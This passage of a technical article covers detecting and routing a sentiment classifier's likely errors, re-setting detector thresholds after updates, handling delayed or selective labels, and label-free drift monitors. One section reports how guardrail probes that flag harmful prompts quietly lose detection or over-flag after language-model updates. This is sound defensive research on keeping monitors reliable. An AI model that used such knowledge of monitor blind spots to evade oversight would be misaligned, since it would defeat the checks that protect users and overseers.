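P(fallback right | x) − P(M_t right | x) > c.

The cost c is measured in errors, so c = 0.1 means that ten uses of the fallback count as much as one error. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) gives a more general cost, with one amount for each query and another for each wrong answer by the expert.

An older result, Chow's rule, covers the case where rejecting an input always costs the same, whatever the input. A classifier should then answer only if its chance of being right is at least 1 − c. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that ranking inputs by the current model's chance of being right is also optimal if the fallback is equally accurate on every input. If that accuracy is a and the detector's score q is the true risk of error, the system should route when

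q > (1 − a) + c.

The threshold is 20% for a fallback that is right 90% of the time and has a cost of 0.1, and 23% for a free fallback that is right 77% of the time.

Real fallbacks are seldom equally accurate on every input. Jitkrittum and colleagues paired a general image classifier with a specialist trained on all the dog photographs in ImageNet but only 2–4% of the others. Routing by the general classifier's confidence sent the specialist many photographs of other things, which it classified poorly. They also scrambled the labels of some classes in CIFAR-100, so neither model could do better than chance on those images. The general classifier had low confidence on them, so routing by confidence sent them to the second model with no benefit. Some StockTwits posts are similarly hard to classify, such as the one that consisted of Apple's ticker symbol and the word "today".

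In both experiments, a small network trained to predict the difference between the two models did better than confidence. When both models were good general classifiers, the network brought little or no gain.

Past versions of a classifier are particularly unreliable fallbacks because they tend to fail on the same inputs as the current model. Some routing methods avoid this problem by assuming a better fallback. *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), for example, assumes that the second model is strictly stronger than the first, so the only question is whether the improvement is worth the price. M_{t−1} has less recent data than M_t and is not stronger, so routing to it requires evidence that it does better than M_t on the posts it receives.

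### Labels from the fallback's own record

The detector's labels don't provide that evidence. A label of 1 means that a later model correctly classified an input the frozen model got wrong. But when the detector flags one of M_t's inputs in month t+1, no model trained on that month's data exists yet, and the fallback consists of M_t and two older models.

Suppose investors turn against Tesla in April and stay pessimistic. March's model labels a cheerful Tesla post "bullish", and April's model labels it "bearish", which matches the tag, so the post gets a 1. The fallback for March's model combines the models of January, February and March. All three learned from a rally, so all three label the post "bullish", and routing it to the fallback doesn't correct the error.

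Now suppose a takeover rumour made investors optimistic about Kellogg in March only. In April, the March model wrongly classifies a Kellogg post as "bullish", while the January and February models classify it as "bearish". This post also gets a 1, but the fallback can correct the error. Past models can correct errors caused by a temporary fluctuation in the newest data, but not those caused by a lasting change that began after all of them were trained. Such lasting changes are a main reason to want a detector.

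Developers could instead make the labels from the fallback's own record:

1. Take a frozen model M_i and build its fallback, A_i, from M_i, M_{i−1} and M_{i−2}, with weights fitted on data up to month i.
2. Run M_i and A_i on held-out posts from month i+1.
3. Label a post +1 if only A_i is right, −1 if only M_i is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong.
4. Train the router to predict this label from M_i's features.
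5. In service, send a post to the fallback if the predicted label is greater than c.

With a squared-error loss, the predicted label estimates the difference between the current model's and the fallback's chances of being right, which is the left side of the optimal rule. Jitkrittum and colleagues trained one of their routers on this target. Mozannar and Sontag also trained from samples of the expert's decisions.

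This scheme gives the Tesla post a 0 and the Kellogg post a +1. The later-model filter is no longer needed, because a post that both M_i and A_i get wrong gets a 0. A wrong tag does harm only when M_i and A_i disagree, because it then reverses the label's sign.

Most labels would be 0. If M_i and A_i disagree on 45 of every 1,000 posts, the 15 usable months of the original record provide about 1,200 labels of +1 or −1. Jitkrittum and colleagues warn that routers overfit easily. In one experiment with the dog specialist, a network with hidden layers of only 64 and 16 units did well on its training set but failed to generalise. A StockTwits router should therefore start with a few inputs, such as M_t's confidence and the predicted class. If running all three models is practical, the most useful input is probably whether M_{t−1} and M_{t−2} agree with M_t.

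### Learning how to mix two models

A system that runs both models on every input can mix their outputs and let the proportions depend on the input. Lai and colleagues do this in Gated Fusion, a method for replacing an old text classifier with a new one. A small network, the gate, reads the new model's features and computes a weight g(x) between 0 and 1. The combined output is

z(x) = (1 − g(x)) · z_old(x)/T + g(x) · z_new(x),

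where z_old and z_new are the models' raw outputs before softmax, and T is a constant that scales the old model's outputs. Unlike the weights in the StockTwits fallback, g(x) differs from post to post.

Lai and colleagues first train the new model alone. They add the gate only in the last pass through the data, because a gate trained from the start quickly learns to favour the old model, which is already fully trained. The old model's parameters stay fixed throughout.

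They tested two upgrades of BERT, one to a larger version and one to ELECTRA, which is pretrained differently. The table shows the percentage of test examples that were negative flips (classified correctly before the upgrade and incorrectly after it) in the upgrade to the larger BERT.

| Task | New model alone | Equal mix of old and new | Gated Fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 2.18 | 1.06 | 0.78 |
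| Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 4.12 | 1.67 | 1.18 |
| Whether a passage answers a question | 2.72 | 1.04 | 0.73 |

Gated Fusion removed an average of 62% of the negative flips across both upgrades and all three tasks, with no loss of accuracy. In this upgrade, however, an equal mix alone removed more than half of the flips, so the gate's own contribution was modest.

Gated Fusion didn't make the classifiers more accurate either. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the method must have removed positive flips (the new model's corrections of old errors) along with negative ones. On film reviews, negative flips fell by 1.40 percentage points and accuracy by 0.07, so positive flips fell by 1.47. That can be a good trade for a firm whose users dislike new mistakes, but it doesn't help a developer who wants fewer errors from an ageing classifier.

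The gate might reduce errors more if developers trained it on later posts. They could freeze M_i and M_{i−1} and train only the gate on held-out posts from month i+1, repeating this for every month in the record. The gate would then learn when the older model is more accurate on posts from a month that neither model has seen, and developers wouldn't need a separate detector or threshold. Lai and colleagues' experiments don't test this, because their old and new models were trained on the same task data.

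Both models have to stay in service. When Lai and colleagues dropped the old one after training, accuracy held up but the negative flips returned. Storing the old model's outputs for inputs it has already seen recovers part of the benefit, but would rarely help with a stream of new posts. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* removes the need to run both models by training the new one to preserve the old one's correct answers. On a CIFAR-100 classifier with newly added classes, this cut negative flips from 14.0% to 9.3%.

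Sheng and Lu propose selective routing for language models, which returns an input to the old model only if the new one seems likely to get it wrong where the old one was right. Low confidence was the best warning sign on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while measures of how far the two models' probabilities differed helped more often on harder mathematics and code. Combining several of these measures rarely beat the best single one.

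### Withholding the answer

The system can also leave flagged inputs unanswered. For every 1,000 filtered posts, this would avoid BERT's 56 flagged errors and lose 187 right answers, or 3.3 right answers for each error avoided. Leaving them unanswered is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 3.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good. A firm that averages thousands of posts into a sentiment index may be able to do without a quarter of them. But if the detector flags bearish posts more often than bullish ones, an index of the remaining posts will be too optimistic.

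The losses can be much larger when the data has changed. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that choose from a fixed list of options, with thresholds meant to keep the error rate on answered inputs below 10%. Across nine kinds of shifted data, a small model answered 33% of the inputs and a larger one answered 60%. The small model's error rate on the inputs it answered averaged 5.2% but exceeded 10% in 4 of 27 tests, while the larger model's averaged 6.2% and exceeded 10% in 6 of 27.

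On two of the shifted datasets, the small model was wrong on 30–60% of even its most confident 5% of answers, so no confidence threshold could have made it reliable there. A stricter threshold for inputs that looked unfamiliar made little difference. Saeed and colleagues found that distance from familiar data, on its own, predicted errors barely better than chance.

Developers can decide in advance how many right answers they are willing to lose to the fallback. Zhang trained a small model to recognise unanswerable questions and replace the main model's answer with "none of the above". At its default threshold, it caught 92% of the unanswerable questions but also replaced 298 right answers to answerable ones. Zhang then used separate data to choose a threshold that would replace right answers on no more than 0.5% of answerable questions. With that threshold, the model replaced 8 right answers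 on the test questions and caught 74% of the unanswerable ones.

### Asking a person

A human reviewer, like a fallback model, must be right on more than 77% of the flagged posts to improve on M_t. A reviewer who is right on 90% of them, whether or not M_t was right, would correct about 50 of M_t's 56 errors but get about 19 of its 187 right answers wrong. That is a net gain of about 32 right answers from 243 reviews, or nearly eight reviews for each error removed. At 20 seconds per post, reviewing the flagged quarter of an average month's StockTwits posts would take about 16 hours.

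Reviewers may not reach 90% on StockTwits, where the two bank experts in Chen and colleagues' study agreed on a direction for only about 30% of posts. The writer of a post knows the right tag, so a site could ask the writers of flagged posts to add one. For spam or medical images, a trained reviewer is usually a better source of labels.

A fee for each review changes which inputs are worth sending. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies a forecaster that can consult an outside expert for a fee. It does so when the expert's expected squared error plus the fee is lower than its own expected squared error. On one dataset, raising the fee reduced the consultation rate from 100% to 0%. The system receives only the forecasts it requests, whereas a weighted combination like the StockTwits fallback needs every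 member's prediction. Collecting every prediction is practical with three copies of BERT but usually not with three human experts.

People's accuracy also changes during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. The best rule therefore compares the model's accuracy with the expert's at that moment. Mou and colleagues built a system that learns the usual pattern of an expert's accuracy and also uses the expert's recent results.

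In a test on CIFAR-10 images, a routing system that accounted for changes in experts' accuracy over a session raised overall accuracy by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points compared with a system that ignored time. The experts were simulated, and their accuracy followed that of three real annotators. Most of the gain came from knowing how an expert's accuracy usually changed over a session. The expert's recent results mattered more when the expert departed from that pattern.

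A router gets feedback on a reviewer only from the inputs it sends them. If it stops sending posts to a reviewer whose work has become unreliable through tiredness, it can't detect when they have recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally just to collect feedback. On StockTwits, sending the reviewer a few unflagged posts in each batch would provide this feedback and also show how many errors the detector misses.

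## Keeping the detector working as the classifier is updated

The cost of routing depends on how many inputs the detector flags, and that number can change whenever developers update the classifier. An update changes the internal vectors that the detector uses as input, so the same post gets a different score. A threshold that suited March's model may therefore be far too low or too high for April's.

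### How an update moves the scores

Suppose the scores of correctly classified posts follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With a threshold of 0.84, the detector flags 20% of them. If an update raises every post's score by 0.5, the order of the posts and the ROC-AUC don't change, but the detector now flags 37% of the correctly classified posts. A stricter threshold that flagged 1% before the update flags 3.4% afterwards.

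Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured such changes in guardrail probes, which are linear classifiers that read a language model's internal vectors and flag harmful prompts. They set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, froze the probe and the threshold, and replaced the language model with a later version. In 18 tests covering 16 public updates, the share of benign prompts flagged at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, when the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B replaced the base version. In the test where the share fell, the probe's detection rate for harmful prompts dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%, while its ROC-AUC went only from 0.978 to 0.973. The ROC-AUC, which measures only how well a probe ranks harmful prompts above benign ones, never moved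 by more than 0.0058 in any test, so a team that checked it alone would have missed both failures.

Although harm probes don't detect errors, an update can shift their scores in the same way as an error detector's. The problem isn't limited to linear probes. Shire and Kim repeated nine of the tests using a network with one hidden layer, which the StockTwits detector also has, and the false-alarm rate at least doubled in seven of them, compared with eight for the linear probes.

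*Rankings Survive, Scales Drift* (2026), which Shire and Kim also describe, studies probes that predict a vision-language model's mistakes. Further training of the model mostly moved all the probes' scores by a similar amount, which preserved their ranking but made the probabilities wrong. Re-centring the scores on unlabelled inputs corrects a shift that all inputs share. But no correction computed from unlabelled scores alone can work for every update, because the average score can rise in the same way whether the scale has moved or the model is making more errors.

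It is hard to know how far a monthly update would move the scores. In four of Shire and Kim's tests, the update was a late training stage of a model that already followed instructions, and the false-alarm rate changed by at most 22%. Continued training on one more month of posts may have as small an effect. However, the training data can matter more than the amount of training. After only 25 steps of fine-tuning, the false-alarm rate at the worst layer of Mistral-7B was 1.6 times its target with general instructions and 21 times its target with safety data. A sentiment update changes the features that matter most for sentiment errors, so its effect may be closer to that of the safety data.

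### Re-setting the threshold

Shire and Kim corrected the threshold by running 1,000 stored benign prompts through the updated model and moving the threshold to the score that 1% of them reached. This needed no new labels, because the stored prompts were still benign. In all nine tests, it brought the false-alarm rate on other benign prompts to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. But it can't restore lost detection. In the Mistral-7B test with the largest rise, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the correction.

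For an error detector, the stored posts also need tags, since developers have to find out which ones the new classifier gets right. They can reuse the tags they already have:

1. Run the new classifier on tagged posts that it has not trained on.
2. Keep the posts that it classifies correctly.
3. Score these posts with the detector and set the threshold at the score that 20% of them exceed.

Setting the threshold on about 1,500 correctly classified posts gives a false-alarm rate with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Posts from the classifier's training set would make the threshold too low, because the classifier is unusually confident on them.

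A team whose fallback can handle only a limited number of posts may prefer to fix the share flagged, which requires no tags. The threshold is then the score that, say, 24% of the newest posts exceed, but the system can't flag more posts when errors become more common. Shire and Kim tested a similar rule on unlabelled prompts. When harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% of the traffic, the rule raised the threshold as if the update had caused the extra high scores, and the probes caught only 21–32% of harmful prompts.

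Re-setting the threshold works only if the ranking has survived the update, and it doesn't always. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) finds that compressing a model's weights to lower precision mostly leaves frozen probes intact, but that fine-tuning often spoils their ranking. The information usually remains in the vectors, but in a direction that the old probe doesn't measure. Duan recommends testing every probe after a weight update, first trying to map the new vectors onto the old ones without labels, and retraining with labels only if that fails. A mapped probe still needs a new threshold. Shire and Kim found that, with one kind of map, the false-alarm rate was off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in every test.

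New data can also make a threshold useless even when the model has not changed. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) presents a probe that judges whether a video-language model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. On an outside benchmark, the probe was right 13.8% of the time with its old threshold and 86.8% with a threshold chosen using labels from the benchmark. The higher accuracy may not mean that the probe distinguishes the cases well. If the old threshold gave nearly every case the same verdict, giving every case the opposite verdict would have been right about 86% of the time. Developers should therefore check the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, as well as accuracy, after moving a threshold.

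### Labels that arrive late or only for some inputs

On StockTwits, the writer supplies the tag with the post, but in other systems the label arrives later. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) gives the example of payment fraud, which a chargeback confirms only after weeks. In lending and medical screening, labels may appear only for the cases that the system accepts.

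Suppose a classifier lets through 100 fraudulent payments a month, and chargebacks reveal 40 of them within one month, 80 within two and all 100 within three. If developers treat every payment without a chargeback as correctly classified, they will count 40 errors in the latest month on record, 80 in the month before and 100 in each older month. The classifier will seem to be improving even though it makes the same number of errors each month, and a detector trained on this record will underestimate the risk of error on recent kinds of payment.

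The simplest remedy is to leave a payment out of the record until it is three months old, but this makes the record less current. Prati and de Faria instead estimate the missing labels from the classifier's own probabilities, so that a pending payment with a 10% chance of fraud counts as a tenth of a fraud. The estimate depends on the accuracy of those probabilities, which are least reliable just after a concept shift. In their experiments, the method recovered recall on some real datasets but only partly corrected precision and F1.

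Selective labels cause a different bias, which waiting doesn't remove. The table shows a hypothetical month in which the detector catches 60% of the classifier's errors.

| | Inputs | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 600 | 30% |
| Not flagged | 8,000 | 400 | 5% |
| All | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |

If people review only the flagged inputs, the recorded error rate is 30%, and the detector appears to catch every error because nobody checks the inputs it didn't flag. If the system blocks flagged inputs and learns the outcome only for the rest, the recorded error rate is 5%. The next detector then trains without the 600 errors that the current one caught, and it may stop flagging similar errors.

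In the first case, a random audit of the unflagged inputs corrects the record. Reviewers label 400 of the 8,000, chosen at random, and find about 20 errors. Each audited input had a 1 in 20 chance of selection, so it stands for 20 inputs, and the 20 errors stand for 400. Adding the 600 flagged errors gives the right total of 1,000. In general, each labelled input gets a weight of

1 / (its chance of receiving a label),

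and developers should use the same weights when they train the next detector. Otherwise, the flagged inputs will dominate its training set.

The audit needs to be fairly large. With 400 audited inputs, the number of errors found could easily vary by chance from 12 to 28, which would put the estimated detection rate between about 51% and 72%. With 1,600, the range narrows to about 55–66%. If the flagged inputs are the ones missing labels, the random sample has to come from them, for example by letting a few blocked payments through. This costs money, but it is necessary because weighting can't make up for a group of inputs that had no chance of being labeled.

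The StockTwits data has its own selection problem, because writers choose whether to tag their posts. The study left out untagged posts, which may be vaguer and harder to classify, so a detector trained and tested on tagged posts could do worse on the full stream. Measuring how much worse would require readers to label a sample of untagged posts.

### Should new labels retrain the classifier instead?

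One objection to this procedure is that the labelled later samples could be added to the classifier's training data, where they would help prevent errors rather than predict them. Kamath and colleagues compared the two uses in question answering. They either added 2,000 labelled questions from one unfamiliar set to BERT's training data or used them to build the calibrator.

The better use of the labelled questions depended on whether the unfamiliar test questions came from the same set. When they came from a different set, the system with the calibrator could answer 56.1% of all test questions at 80% accuracy, compared with 51.8% for the retrained BERT relying on its own confidence. Retraining was better when they came from the same set, with an average area under the risk–coverage curve of 16.35, compared with 17.87 for the calibrator (lower is better).

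BERT's accuracy on each set suggests why. Training on 2,000 SearchQA questions raised it from 18% to 60% on SearchQA but left it almost unchanged on NewsQA and HotpotQA. The calibrator learned when BERT tends to be overconfident, which applies more generally.

A market usually resembles last month's in most respects, so most of the new labels should go to training the classifier. The detector is for changes that the classifier has not yet been retrained on. Developers can use the same posts for both by first recording the March model's answers to all of April's posts and then training the April model on those posts.

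For an average StockTwits month, this would give about 11,600 labelled answers and 1,500 errors, compared with roughly 100 errors for each pair of model and month in the original design. Only the later-model filter, the final test and the new threshold need posts that April's model has not trained on.

SHIFT-JEV, the system from Saeed and colleagues that withholds uncertain answers, combines retraining and flagging more formally. When a labelled batch arrives from a new kind of data, the system fine-tunes a candidate model on the new data and stored older examples. It keeps the candidate only if accuracy improves significantly on held-out new data and falls by no more than five percentage points on older data. Either way, it sets a separate threshold for withholding answers on the new kind of data.

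With a small language model, SHIFT-JEV reached 70.5% accuracy, more than any of the standard continued-training methods it was compared with. With a larger model, it was 0.4 to 1.4 points behind them because it rejected too many updates. A classifier updated monthly could also reject too many. If the old and new models disagree on 9% of 1,700 held-out posts, or 153 posts, the new model would have to be right on at least 85 of those to pass Saeed and colleagues' significance test. That is a gain of one percentage point in accuracy, so an update that really was one point better would fail about half the time.

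### Monitoring the whole stream

Between audits, developers can check for problems with monitors that need no labels. These monitors evaluate a batch of inputs as a whole, so an alarm can prompt a team to investigate but doesn't identify which inputs to send to the fallback.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposed a monitor called D3M, which is meant to ignore harmless changes in the inputs. It uses a classifier whose last layer can produce many slightly different versions of its answers. For batches of familiar inputs, D3M finds the version that disagrees most with the classifier's usual answers and records the disagreement rate. Once deployed, it computes the same rate for each new batch and raises an alarm if the rate is higher than 90% of the recorded ones, so about one in ten familiar batches should cause a false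 alarm.

The table gives the percentage of batches that triggered an alarm on three datasets where the classifier was known to do worse. Detectron, an earlier method, also looks for disagreement, but it needs the original training data and further training after the classifier is deployed. The last row shows a method that only checks whether the classifier's output probabilities have changed.

| Method | Heart disease, 10 patients | Heart disease, 50 | New CIFAR-10 photographs, 10 | New CIFAR-10 photographs, 50 | Tissue slides, 10 | Tissue slides, 50 |
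|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 38 | 69 | 40 | 74 | 89 | 99 |
| Detectron | 24 | 82 | 37 | 83 | 97 | 96 |
| Change in output probabilities | 13 | 46 | 7 | 12 | 16 | 87 |

On the new CIFAR-10 photographs, which look much like the old ones, the last method raised alarms about as often as it would by chance. Disagreement was far more informative. But D3M's results were erratic on small batches, and on the heart disease data they varied widely between runs even with 50 patients. In a test on hospital records, a model trained on patients from before 2018 performed almost as well on patients from later years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm.

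Tracking how often the classifier predicts each class needs less computation. In Saeed and colleagues' tests, comparing these counts over windows of 50 inputs detected 95–99% of changes in class frequencies. Monitors of confidence and internal vectors missed these changes. On StockTwits, a jump in the share of posts labelled "bullish" might only mean that investors had become more optimistic, so it would justify an audit but not, by itself, a new classifier.

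None of these monitors would detect a concept shift like the one in the job-cuts example. Detecting one requires labels, and even with labels the current classifier's error rate can be misleading. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) tested a group of decision trees that learns from each labelled input as it arrives. A separate monitor added up the group's excess errors and raised an alarm when the total passed a limit.

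With a high limit, the monitor missed every sudden rise of more than 24 percentage points in the error rate, because the trees recovered before the total reached it. With a lower limit, it missed 8% of rises of about 33 points but 96% of rises of 50 points, because the trees adapted faster to a larger change.

A classifier updated monthly recovers more slowly, but the updates can still keep its error rate steady while the meaning of the posts changes a great deal. A frozen model can't recover, so its errors on each new month's posts show how far the data have moved. The record already contains several frozen models, and developers should keep running at least one.

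### A monthly routine

At the end of each month, a team can work through the following steps:

1. Run the frozen models on the month's labelled inputs before any model trains on them, and add the answers to the record. Leave out inputs whose labels may still be on their way, and weight audited ones.
2. Measure the detector's detection rate, false-alarm rate and precision over the month, and compare them with what softmax confidence would have achieved with the same number of flags.
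3. Update the classifier and test it on inputs held back from training.
4. Retrain the detector on the longer record, and recalibrate its scores on recent, unfiltered inputs.
5. Re-set the threshold with the new classifier's vectors.
6. Over the next month, audit a random sample of unflagged inputs, and label more of them if a monitor raises an alarm.

The order of the last few steps matters because any change to the classifier or the detector makes an earlier threshold out of date.

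Precision alone is a poor measure of whether the detector still works, because it also falls when the classifier makes fewer errors. A fall in the detection rate is a clearer warning. The test portion of an average StockTwits month would contain about 410 flagged posts, so a precision of 23% has a margin of error of about four points, and a fall to 20% in a single month could be due to chance. Three months of results are a better basis for a decision.

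Precision does determine whether routing still pays. With r and s again as the shares of flagged errors repaired and flagged right answers spoiled, the break-even condition for routing becomes

precision > s / (r + s).

With r = 40% and s = 10%, the minimum precision is 20%. At the detection and false-alarm rates reported for BERT's detector, precision falls below 20% once the classifier's error rate is under about 5.5%. The detector would then do harm, even though it ranked posts as well as before. Developers should first try a higher threshold, and stop using the detector if no threshold gives a gain.

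The team should also retire the detector if softmax confidence finds as many errors with the same number of flags over several months, or if a detector retrained on the newest vectors still ranks errors poorly. If nobody can pay for audits, the team can't tell whether either has happened, and that is a good reason to switch to softmax confidence. Continuing to store the frozen models' answers after the switch costs little, and the team would need them to train a new detector if the classifier's errors became more frequent again.
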